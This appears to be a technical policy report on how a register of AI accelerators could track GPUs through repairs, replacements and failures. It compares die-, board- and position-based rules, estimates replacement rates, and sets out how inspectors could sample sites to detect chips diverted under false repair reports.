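New START, the treaty with the most careful identifiers, had the fewest objects to follow. It limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and its inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. An order of 50 GB300 racks has 3,600 GPUs, about five times the deployment limit. The number of GPUs that two of the Chinese repair shops could together repair in a year is twelve times the limit.

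The five-day notices could still work at this scale, because software can send them. A country with 1,000 depot visits a year would need about 2,000 notices, one for each departure and one for each return or replacement, which is five or six a day. Inspectors couldn't follow up on every notice in person, so they would have to pick a sample. The Autopilot service is a closer model in this respect, since it handles large numbers of computers without anyone visiting them.

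Autopilot is a less helpful guide to how quickly errors would be noticed. An employee who sees another company's sign-in page will complain the same day, but a GPU works equally well whether or not its register entry is correct, so its owner may never notice a mistake. Errors in a chip register could therefore last for years, as they did at Millstone, unless inspectors looked for them.

The registers also differ in what happens when someone replaces the designated part. Replacing a gun's receiver or a laptop's motherboard is a practical repair, and the rest of the object goes back into use under a new identity. Nobody is known to replace a compute die inside a finished accelerator package, so a rule based on the die would rarely have to cover an accelerator with a new die and old parts. The accelerator's server can still go back into use with a new module, as a laptop does with a new motherboard.

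Another advantage of a missile's first stage and a gun's receiver over a GPU's silicon is that their numbers remain readable when the object is broken. An inspector can read the serial number on a rusted receiver, but generally needs a working GPU to read its UUID or check its device key. The treaties' practice of copying the number to a visible place is therefore worth adopting. If the register stored each GPU's UUID and board serial number as a linked pair, an inspector could at least use the label on a dead module to look up which silicon should be inside. As with a missile in its canister, the inspector could check the pair only after a repair got the GPU running again or a laboratory opened the package.

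The last difference is who does the repairs. Federal rules require aircraft mechanics to make an entry in the maintenance record, and licensed gunsmiths have to keep a log. Independent GPU repair shops generally have no such duty, so rules modeled on aviation or firearms would work best for the manufacturers' own depots. For other repairs, the register would depend on the owner to report what changed.

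## Which part should a chip inventory follow?

Nvidia already runs an inventory service for accelerators, called Fleet Intelligence, and its entries follow servers rather than GPUs. The service collects reports from software that owners install on their machines. It lists each machine by host name, and users click on a machine to see details of its GPUs, according to *Inventory*, a page of Nvidia's user guide. Customers were monitoring more than 100,000 GPUs this way at the end of November, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia now plans to require the service for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States.

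A register could follow the compute die, the board that carries it, or every part through a set of linked records. No published proposal appears to compare these options, so the definitions, comparison and worked record below are original analysis.

### Four rules

| Rule | What an entry follows | Identifier in the entry | When the entry ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | One named compute die in each accelerator | A number fixed in the silicon, such as the ECID, or the per-device identifier in its place | An inspector certifies the die's destruction |
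| Board | The module, or the board that holds the GPU in a rack system | The board's serial number | The owner proves that the board is scrap |
| Position | One GPU socket in one server | The server's serial number and the module ID | The owner retires the server or leaves the socket empty |
| Linked records | The named compute die, with separate records for its module, baseboard and server | A number for each part, and the dates on which each part joined and left the next | An inspector certifies the die's destruction |

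Two GPUs share a board in a GB300 rack, so under the board rule each entry would have to give the GPU's place on the board as well as the serial number. A clerk can use nvidia-smi to see which GPUs share a board, because the driver gives them the same board ID, according to Nvidia's manual.

Under the linked-records rule, the register has to specify which record counts as the accelerator. A server with eight H100s would have eight die records, eight module records, one baseboard record and one server record, so counting every record would give 18 accelerators instead of eight. In this report's version, only die records count toward the total, so the rule gives the same count as the die rule but also keeps a history.

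### Seven repairs under each rule

A rule gives the right result if every accelerator has exactly one entry and that entry still refers to the same silicon. This standard suits an inspector looking for diverted chips. A regulator interested only in computing capacity would object much less to the position rule.

The table shows what happens to the original accelerator's entry, assuming that clerks apply each rule correctly and the depot does not change serial numbers.

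| Repair | Die | Board | Position | Linked records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One module swapped | Keeps | Keeps | Wrongly keeps it for the replacement | Keeps |
| Baseboard swapped, same GPUs | Keeps all eight | Keeps all eight | Keeps all eight, but GPUs may trade entries | Keeps all eight |
| Baseboard swapped, eight new GPUs | Keeps all eight | Keeps all eight | Wrongly keeps all eight for the replacements | Keeps all eight |
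| Memory channel disabled | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps, with a note |
| Package moved to another board | Keeps | Wrongly ends it, or duplicates it if the old board's entry stays open | Keeps it only if the GPU returns to its socket | Keeps |
| Server serial number rewritten | Keeps all eight | Keeps all eight | Duplicates all eight | Keeps all eight |
| Refurbished module sent to another owner | Keeps | Keeps, if the package is still on its board | Opens a new entry with no connection to the old one | Keeps |

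When a module leaves for repair, its entry stays open and lists the depot as its location. The replacement needs its own entry, unless it already has one from its time in a spares cabinet.

The board rule works only if the clerk records the module's serial number, because baseboard numbers lead to double entries after a baseboard swap.

Under the position rule, rewriting a server's number produces sixteen entries for eight GPUs, because the server looks new and the old eight entries stay open. The rule can also miss a real change. If the owner copies the number to an older server and sells the original, the eight entries stay open for GPUs that were never on the list.

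The position rule therefore fails in the most ordinary repair, replacing one GPU. The board rule fails mainly when a depot separates a package from its board, and it is unclear whether anyone does this with data-center GPUs. The die rule and the linked-records rule get all seven cases right, so the choice between them depends on what the register can do when nobody can read the die.

### What each rule has going for it

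An inventory that follows the position takes the least work. The clerk needs no identifier from the accelerator, so the rule works for every maker's chips. Nvidia's service usually lists a new server within five minutes of the software starting. A limit on computing capacity also doesn't depend on which eight H100s are in a server.

A server's inventory entry can look unchanged after all its GPUs have been replaced. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* describes two dates for each server, the date of first enrollment, which stays the same if the server enrolls again, and the date of removal. Keeping a dated entry for removed equipment is good practice, but both dates apply to the server rather than its GPUs. If a server enrolled in January got a new baseboard with eight new GPUs in March, its enrollment date would still be in January and it would have no removal date.

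Nvidia's service collects data on individual GPUs, and the code for its reporting software uses UUIDs to match each GPU across its tools. An inspector with two reports that both listed UUIDs could find the swap by comparing them. But the inspector would then be following a different rule, because the UUID belongs to the GPU.

Owners can also download a signed copy of the inventory. The signature proves that the service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, but Nvidia doesn't publish these signatures in a public log. An owner could therefore withhold a report that raises questions, and an inspector would have to ask Nvidia whether any were missing.

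The board rule could be applied immediately because warranty records already contain module serial numbers, and an inspector can read the label even on a permanently dead module. The serial number also nearly always stays with the silicon when a module is removed, since nobody has documented moving an H100 package to another board.

If entries follow boards, an owner who knows this and wants to sell an H100 secretly has a reason to move its package to an unregistered board and put a scrap package on the registered one. The registered board's label would still match the register, and so would its electronic serial number if the board could still report it. The work is difficult and might ruin the package, but the absence of such transplants today is weak evidence of what people would do once a register gave them a reason.

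The die is the part that makes an accelerator worth controlling, and no known repair replaces it. Tracking the die is also the rule closest to existing proposals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes giving each state-of-the-art chip a unique digital ID, or physically adding one during production.

An inspector needs more than a list of dies. nacicankaya separates two levels of accounting. The first measures how much of the world's computing hardware the register covers, and the second identifies which chips are missing and who last had them. A list of dies is enough for the first if TSMC supplies a total to compare it with, but the second requires a record of who held each die and when. The die is also hidden under a heat sink.

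Linked records provide that history, connect each die to something visible, and can explain a mismatch between a GPU's UUID and its board number.

The register would require more bookkeeping, but software can do most of it. For 1,000 accelerators in 125 eight-GPU servers, it would need 2,250 records instead of 1,000, plus 2,125 links between them. Deckhouse, a platform for managing servers, already checks every physical server every five minutes and records each component that has arrived, left or moved.

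More records also mean more chances for a mistake. Mistakes matter less if only dies count toward the total, because a clerk who forgets to record a new baseboard leaves a gap in the history but doesn't change the accelerator count. Deliberate lies are harder to deal with because software on the owner's machines can report false links, so someone other than the owner needs to sign the records of important events.

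### Packages with several compute dies

Nvidia's product names are a poor guide to the number of accelerators because the company briefly switched to counting dies. It was counting packages again by the CES trade show in January 2026, according to Lockwood's notes on its GPUs. The specification in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from rack builder GIGABYTE, now lists 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four.

The later Rubin Ultra generation is more confusing because Nvidia has reused names from the period when it counted dies. Heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains that the 2025 version of the NVL576 was a rack with 144 packages of four compute dies each. In 2026 the same name means eight racks of 72 GPUs, according to the SemiAnalysis newsletter article *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026). The NVL144 is now a single rack with 144 packages, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*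 also reports.

| Name | Accelerators under the 2025 meaning | Accelerators under the 2026 meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | 72, with two compute dies each | 144 |
| NVL576 | 144, with four compute dies each | 576 |

A clerk with only an invoice for ten NVL576 systems could open 1,440 entries by counting packages or 5,760 by counting compute dies. The register should therefore take its count from the maker's software and record the number of compute dies in a separate field.

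One option is to open an entry for every compute die. This rule would be simple to define, but a B300 has two compute dies, so it would have two entries that always moved together, and every repair would require two identical updates. A register of B300s would also be twice as long as the owner's stock list.

Another option is to identify the accelerator by its whole set of compute dies. This would catch any change inside the package. But if one die's number became unreadable, the set would no longer match, and the register would need another rule for whether a partial match was enough.

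Naming one die for each model works better. For example, Nvidia could declare that a B300's entry follows the die that holds its device key. If Nvidia disclosed the other die's number, the register would store it as a supporting detail. For Nvidia's GPUs, the per-device identifier already gives one number per accelerator, so a register could start with that until Nvidia specified which die the number belongs to.

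Following a named die would prevent a tie after a repair that nobody can yet do. Suppose two B300s each have one dead compute die, and a future depot combines the two good dies in one package. A register that followed the majority of the original compute dies would have a tie, because each GPU contributed one die. With a named die, the working GPU takes the identity of the named die it contains. If the other named die is dead, its entry stays open until an inspector certifies its destruction. The same rule would work for packages with four or eight dies.

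The die rule is easy to apply to single-die accelerators such as Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, a processor for running AI models, but it can create many entries for little computing power. A rack holds 256 LPUs, and HotHardware puts the performance of each at 1/25 that of a Rubin GPU, so the register would have 256 entries for about as much computing as ten Rubin GPUs provide. Each entry therefore needs a field for capacity if the register also supports limits on computing power. Labels would also be hard to check. Patel and colleagues describe trays with eight LPUs on the top of the board and eight on the underside, so an inspector looking down into a tray would see half of them.

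### GPUs too damaged to report an identifier

The main weakness of the die rule is that a dead GPU cannot report which die it contains. Suppose an owner of 1,000 accelerators has 100 dead modules on a shelf, and the register has 100 open entries for the dies that should be inside them. The inspector can confirm that the two counts match but cannot match any module to its entry.

If the records link each module's label to the die last seen on that module, the inspector can check 100 specific pairs. A thief could still move the labels, but would need 100 substitutes with the right dies instead of 100 pieces of scrap.

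If a GPU can't communicate with its driver, the maker might still be able to read its fuses through the test port, as long as that part of the chip has power. Reading every module this way would be too slow, but an inspector could send a sample to the maker. If 20 of 100 modules were substitutes, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 90% of the time.

The register should mark these entries as "unconfirmed" and leave them open. It also needs a time limit, or an owner could sell GPUs and keep reporting them as dead for years. After 180 days, for example, the owner might have to repair the module, hand it over or have an inspector witness its destruction. An owner may reasonably want to keep dead modules longer for spare parts. The depot could then remove and surrender the package, and the owner could keep the board.

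If a GPU fails before anyone has registered it, the register has no earlier reading and would depend on the maker's record of which die it put on which module. This is a good reason for the maker to open the entry at the factory.

### Makers that publish no die-level identifier

The die rule doesn't work for an accelerator whose maker doesn't disclose an identifying number for the die. This may be true of Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors. A maker that keeps such a number private could disclose it to the register alone.

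Some makers may have no such number, or may refuse to provide it. Linked records still work, because the die field can stay empty and the chain can begin at the module. The entry then follows the board, with all the weaknesses of the board rule, but the accelerator still has an entry, which it would not have under a strict die rule.

Each entry should show how strong its evidence is:

| Grade | Evidence for the accelerator's identity | Example |
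|---|---|---|
| A | A valid signature made with the device key | A working H100 or B300 |
| B | A silicon identifier read through software | A working A100 |
| C | A board serial number or label only | A dead GPU, or one whose maker discloses no silicon identifier |

If inspectors treated all grades alike, a maker could benefit from grade C because its customers would have less to prove. Inspectors could remove that advantage by visiting sites with many grade C entries more often. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* recommends a similar approach to checking how chips are made, with the strongest checks reserved for the most critical chips. An entry's grade can also change. A dead H100 falls from A to C and returns to A if a depot repairs it.

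### Commercial secrecy

Die numbers reveal more than serial numbers, because an ECID typically shows which wafer a die came from. If a competitor could read the whole register and found about 45 registered H100 dies from each wafer of roughly 60, it could infer that about three quarters of the dies were good enough to sell. TSMC and Nvidia would want to keep that figure private, and owners would want to do the same with the number of accelerators at each site. A linked history would also reveal how often each model fails.

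The makers' objection is reasonable, but it applies to publishing the numbers, not to recording them. nacicankaya suggests that TSMC could keep individual chip IDs private and disclose them to inspectors with clearance when needed. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* favors neutral third parties and data-sharing methods that protect privacy. Huizenga's text for the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department consider ways to share information across a chip's life "while protecting confidential intellectual property", though only as part of a later assessment.

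A register could replace each die number with a code calculated from the number and a secret. If each owner used a different secret, its data would be private, but nobody could see that two inventories listed the same die. Under the toy rule from the Merkle tree example, the code would be the last two digits of 3 times the die number plus 7 times the secret. Die 45 would become 84 in a register that used the secret 7, but 49 in a university's own inventory that used the secret 2.

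The register's operator should therefore hold one secret and calculate all the codes. Die 45 would then have the code 84 in every inventory, and a second owner who tried to register it would trigger a warning. Even with a proper cryptographic function in place of the toy rule, the operator would briefly see each die's number, so the makers would probably insist that a neutral body run the register.

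An inspector on site could send a number read from a GPU and get back only that GPU's entry. The public could see totals by country and model. Repair histories could stay between the owner, the depot and the inspectors.

### A GPU fails and returns to service elsewhere

Suppose a cloud company owns an H100 whose compute die has the code D-1. The accelerator sits on module M-1, in a server with baseboard B-1. On March 1, 2027, its record looks like this:

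| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Compute die, counted as the accelerator | D-1 |
| Model | H100, one compute die |
| Module | M-1, since January 10 |
| Baseboard and socket | B-1, socket 5, since January 10 |
| Server | S-1, since January 10 |
| Owner and holder | Cloud company |
| Condition | Working, all memory channels on |
| Last proof of identity | Grade A, report signed by D-1 on February 1 |

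Two days later the GPU fails, and the cloud company exchanges it under warranty. Nvidia's depot then finds that the old module's board can't be repaired and moves the package to another board. This version of the case is the hardest for a register to handle, and it may be rare or nonexistent for H100s.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Change to the records | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | D-1 stops responding | D-1 becomes "unconfirmed", grade C | Cloud company |
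| March 5 | A technician removes M-1, seals it in a numbered bag and ships it | M-1 leaves B-1 | Cloud company and the technician's employer |
| March 5 | The technician installs M-2, a spare that carries die D-2 | M-2 joins B-1 in socket 5, and D-2 passes from Nvidia to the cloud company | Nvidia, the cloud company and D-2 |
| March 9 | The depot receives M-1 with the seal intact | D-1 passes to Nvidia | Cloud company and the depot |
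| April 20 | The depot moves the package to board M-3 and starts the GPU | D-1 leaves M-1 and joins M-3, and returns to grade A | Depot and D-1 |
| April 22 | The depot scraps the old board | M-1's record closes | Depot |
| June 1 | A university buys M-3 | D-1 passes to the university | Nvidia and the university |
| June 8 | The university installs M-3 | M-3 joins baseboard B-2, socket 2, in server S-2 | University and D-1 |

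"D-1" in the last column means the GPU signs a report with its device key in reply to a random number from the register. Both parties sign each change of owner. Otherwise, the cloud company could sell the GPU privately and report that it had sent the module to Nvidia.

Each event also contains a hash of the previous one. If someone later deleted the March 5 event, the hash in the next event would no longer match the event before it. To hide the deletion, the next event's signers would have to sign a false version of it.

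The register has two open die entries throughout, which is correct because there are two accelerators. The cloud company is responsible for both between March 5 and March 9, while the old module is in transit. Under the board rule, M-1 would disappear in April and M-3 would look like a new accelerator. Under the position rule, the entry for socket 5 of server S-1 would show no events.

Parts of this process already exist. Under a framework Nvidia has published for managing equipment, owners record stable identifiers and serial numbers on delivery, and keep evidence of custody when equipment moves to a new use. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software includes its attestation tools, so it could probably collect the signed reports. The process still lacks the dated links between parts, and a depot that reports its work to the same register as the owners.

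The record is weakest for the 48 days from March 3 to April 20, when the register has only a label and a seal number and no one can prove which die is on the module. D-1's signature on April 20 settles the question, because a substitute die couldn't have produced it. If the depot had found a different die under an intact seal, the substitution would almost certainly have happened before shipment, while the cloud company held the module. If the seal had been broken, the inspector would also have to question the carrier and the depot.

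## How would inspectors reconcile an inventory with a repaired data center?

Tracing one failed H100 from a cloud company to a university took eight dated events. A large site has many such failures, and the inspector's workload depends on how often technicians replace accelerators. Operators rarely publish that number. They more often report interruptions, when a training job stops, but an interruption doesn't always mean a new accelerator was installed, because many jobs resume on the same GPUs and a repair can leave the accelerator in place.

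### How often do technicians replace accelerators?

Interruptions can far outnumber hardware faults. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 38,236 failures with clear error signals in three months. Of these, 188 were GPU memory errors and 76 were unavailable GPUs, together 0.7% of the total. The largest group, CUDA errors, can come from broken hardware or from a programmer's mistake. A machine's removal from a job is also weak evidence that anything in it is broken, because ByteDance removes whole groups of suspect machines when finding the faulty one would take longer.

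Many faults can be fixed without replacing parts. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs, and the share was 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. IBM's most frequent fault was a slow connection between a GPU and its server, and a reset fixed it at least 95% of the time (*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024)).

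Meta's recent figures give a rough upper estimate of how many replacements to expect. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job with about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 10.5 interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs' memory, processors or cooling contacts caused 32% of the interruptions. If each of these faults had led to a replacement, Meta would have replaced 3.3% of its GPUs a year.

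The true figure could be higher, because some faults that Meta filed under other devices also involved GPUs. It could also be lower, because one bad server can stop a job many times. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

An older estimate that 9% of GPUs fail each year still circulates. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* derived it from Meta's 2024 report on training Llama 3, in which GPU and memory faults caused 220 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. The calculation counts every one of those interruptions as a dead GPU. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives one H100 failure per 50,000 hours, or 17.5% a year. Dividing the Llama run's 21 million GPU-hours by all 419 of its unexpected interruptions, whatever their cause, gives almost exactly the same 50,000 hours.

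There is little direct evidence of replacements. Lablup helps run a Korean cluster of 504 B200s, and its *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 21 failures over 55 days, 13 of them in GPU hardware. It documents one GPU replacement, a rate of 1.3% a year. Because this is based on a single event, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 7%.

*AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, by Goedecke, gives other evidence for low failure rates. On Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, more than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled cages survived three years, so on average fewer than 1.7% failed per year. The head of Amazon's cloud business also said in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server, but this is less informative because a server can stay in use after technicians have replaced every GPU in it.

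The highest estimate is from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who said in a March 2026 interview that around 15% of deployed Blackwell GPUs have to go through the returns process. Some only need plugging back in, and others go back to Nvidia or its partners. His figure isn't an annual rate. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM. Many of those failures needed repair by the vendor, but the rates are for failures, not replacements.

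A few percent a year therefore seems the most likely rate for an established site. A site full of new Blackwells could have a much higher rate.

### How quickly does the list go out of date?

A hypothetical site has 100,000 accelerators in eight-GPU servers. Each year its technicians replace 5% of the modules, which is 5,000 accelerators. They also replace 1% of the 12,500 baseboards with the GPUs attached, which is another 1,000 accelerators. In total, about 6,000 identities change a year, or about 115 a week.

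If nobody updates the register for a quarter, about 1,500 entries (1.5%) are stale, meaning that the accelerator in the listed socket is no longer the listed one. Suppose an inspector checks 300 entries at random. The chance that one entry is correct is 0.985, so the chance that all 300 are correct is 0.985 multiplied by itself 300 times. In general, if a share *s* of the entries is stale and the inspector checks *n* of them:

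chance of finding at least one stale entry = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

With quarterly updates, the chance of finding at least one stale entry is 1 − 0.985^300, or about 99%, and the inspector would find 4 or 5 on average. With weekly updates, at most 115 entries are stale, so the chance falls to about 29% and the inspector would usually find none.

The next table repeats the calculation with rates from the sources. The last two columns give the chance that a sample of 300 contains a stale entry just before the next update is due.

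| Replaced per year | Basis | Stale after a quarter | Quarterly updates | Weekly updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | Lablup's single replacement | 325 | 62% | 7% |
| 3.3% | Salpekar and colleagues, if every GPU fault led to a replacement | 825 | 92% | 17% |
| 6% | Illustrative example | 1,500 | 99% | 29% |
| 15% | Patel, if every return were a replacement within one year | 3,750 | Almost 100% | 58% |

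Even at the lowest rate, an inspector who arrives at the end of a quarter is more likely than not to find a mismatch at an honest site.

Rack systems would make this worse. In a GB300 rack, replacing one failed GPU usually means replacing its whole four-GPU tray, so 5,000 failures a year could change up to 20,000 identities.

### The inspection

The owner first submits every outstanding update and repair report by a set deadline. The inspector then closes the list and reveals which servers are in the sample. A repair report that arrives after the inspector has found a mismatch is much weaker evidence, because the owner already knows what the report has to explain.

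Sampling whole servers saves a lot of work, because a random sample of 300 accelerators would be spread over nearly 300 servers, while 38 servers hold 304. In the example, about 10% of servers would have at least one stale entry after a quarter, so checking 38 servers still gives a 98% chance of finding a stale entry. The inspector should choose some servers from the register and others by position in the hall, since a sample drawn only from the register would never include a server the owner had left off.

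The sample also has to cover accelerators that aren't in use. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) project in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that a large system would need 5% to 20% more capacity than its jobs require, to make up for failed GPUs. A site with 100,000 working accelerators might therefore have thousands more on standby or in a storeroom.

Next, the inspector reads the labels and the software identifiers and compares both with the register. A script can collect the UUIDs of the whole site, but it runs on the owner's machines, so the inspector uses the hands-on sample to check it. Reading labels means opening servers, and in ordinary large-scale training, losing one server stops the whole job. To limit the disruption, the operator could pause the job just after it saves its progress and then continue on spare servers. During most of the training that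 Lablup studied, the job saved its progress about every 2.2 hours. Lablup's site kept 3 of its 63 servers spare. At the same ratio, a site with 12,500 servers would have about 600 spares, many more than the 38 it needs.

The inspector then requests attestation from each GPU in the sample. Some may not respond because they are out of service. On the Delta supercomputer, the average GPU server was available 99.5% of the time. At that rate, about 500 of 100,000 accelerators would be out of service at any moment, and a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 78% of the time.

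A GPU that doesn't respond may need only a reboot. Cui and colleagues describe a fault that took a Delta server out of service for 23 hours, until a reboot fixed it. Before accepting a warranty claim, Nvidia recommends that customers check the power cables and reseat the card. An inspector can ask for similar steps before accepting that an accelerator has failed permanently.

The last step is to match each mismatch to a repair and trace the accelerator that came out. A sample of 300 might turn out like this (the numbers are invented):

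| Finding | Entries | What the inspector checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every identifier matches | 293 | Nothing further | Confirmed |
| A different GPU is in the socket, and the register has a repair report | 4 | The depot's receipt for the old GPU and the supplier's record of the new one | Explained if both exist |
| The listed GPU is in another server | 1 | The other server and its missing GPU | Explained |
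| The GPU doesn't answer | 1 | The label, then attestation after a reboot | Unconfirmed until it answers |
| A different GPU is in the socket, and nobody can locate the old one | 1 | Storerooms, shipping records and the depot | Unexplained |

### What separates an honest replacement from a false report?

When a listed GPU is missing from a server and another is in its place, the server looks the same whether the old GPU was honestly replaced or sold under a false repair report. The two cases differ in what happened to the old GPU and in whether anyone besides the owner has a record of that.

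A real failure usually leaves some records. Besides the log and diagnostic results for a warranty return, Nvidia may ask what the GPU was doing when it failed, how often the failure occurs, how to reproduce it and whether the board is visibly damaged. Nvidia rejects returns for failures that occur only with the memory's error correction turned off.

This file is useful to an inspector, but the owner produces most of it. Records from the other parties to the repair are stronger evidence: Nvidia's approval of the return, the carrier's delivery record, the depot's receipt with the old GPU's serial number, and the supplier's shipment record for the new one. An owner acting alone can write a convincing repair report but can't easily create matching records at other companies. The best evidence is a signature that the old GPU produces with its device key after the depot has repaired it.

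Monitoring data can also provide an outside record. At the cluster Lablup studied, five companies, including Nvidia, shared one set of measurements. If an owner falsely claimed that a missing GPU had failed, the other companies' data would show it working normally until the day it disappeared.

Inspectors shouldn't reject a repair record just because it looks irregular, though. The replaced GPU at that cluster never produced any of the error codes that usually signal a fault. It used up 254 spare memory rows in 55 days, and then its server stopped detecting it. An inspector who required an error code would have rejected the only replacement that Lablup documents. Repeated repairs in one place aren't suspicious by themselves either, since one of the cluster's 63 servers accounted for three of the ten failures that error codes identified.

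An unusually high replacement rate across a whole site is more informative. If similar sites with the same accelerator model replace 3% of their units a year and one site replaces 12%, inspectors should check more of that site's repairs. Published rates vary too much to set a threshold, so inspectors would have to compare sites using the register's own data.

### Failed and destroyed units

If the failed accelerators are still on site, the inspector checks their labels against the register and sends a sample of the modules to the maker for identification.

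An owner might offer to mail in all the dead modules or show them on video. CSET considers both methods less robust than timed signals for checking where chips are, but a dead module can't respond to a timed signal. Mailing the module lets a laboratory examine it. Video is a poor substitute because it mostly shows a heat sink and a sticker.

Destruction is harder to prove afterward, because crushing a package also destroys the means of identifying it. A scrap dealer's receipt for 200 kilograms of circuit boards doesn't account for any particular accelerator. The inspector therefore has to complete these checks first and can then watch the packages go into the crusher. A crushed board with no package on it isn't evidence that the accelerator was destroyed, since the package may be on another board.

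### Why unexplained mismatches matter more

The number of mismatches mostly measures how recently someone updated the register. Suppose site A sends no updates for a quarter and has 1,500 mismatches, but inspectors can trace every old accelerator to a depot or storeroom. Site B updates its register weekly and has only 115 mismatches, but nobody can find 30 of its old accelerators. Ranking the sites by total mismatches would make site B look far better, even though it may have lost 30 accelerators and site A only has bad paperwork.

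Small losses also add up. If site B lost 30 accelerators every quarter, it would lose 120 a year, enough to fill 15 servers. 120 H100s would be seven and a half times the monitoring threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

A random sample of the whole site would probably miss the unexplained cases. If there are 30 among 100,000 accelerators, a sample of 300 has only about a 9% chance of including one. Suppose the site reported 1,500 replacements that quarter, including those 30. If the inspector picks 150 of these reports at random and asks to see each old accelerator or proof of what happened to it, the chance of reaching at least one of the 30 is about 96%. This works only for removals that the owner reported as repairs, so the inspector still needs the general sample to look for the rest.

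One unexplained case in a random sample of 300 suggests about 330 across the site, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 1,800, so inspectors should check more repair reports before accusing anyone. Finding no unexplained cases would still leave some doubt. If 1% of the site's accelerators, or 1,000, were unaccounted for, a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

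If a unit reported as failed is missing, that doesn't prove it was diverted. It may be in transit, in an unlabeled box at the depot, or in a scrap bin because a technician thought it was worthless. But the owner's report may be the only evidence that it failed, so its entry should stay open under the owner's name, with its location marked as unknown. If the unit later responds to an attestation request while installed in another company's server, the inspector can ask how it got there.
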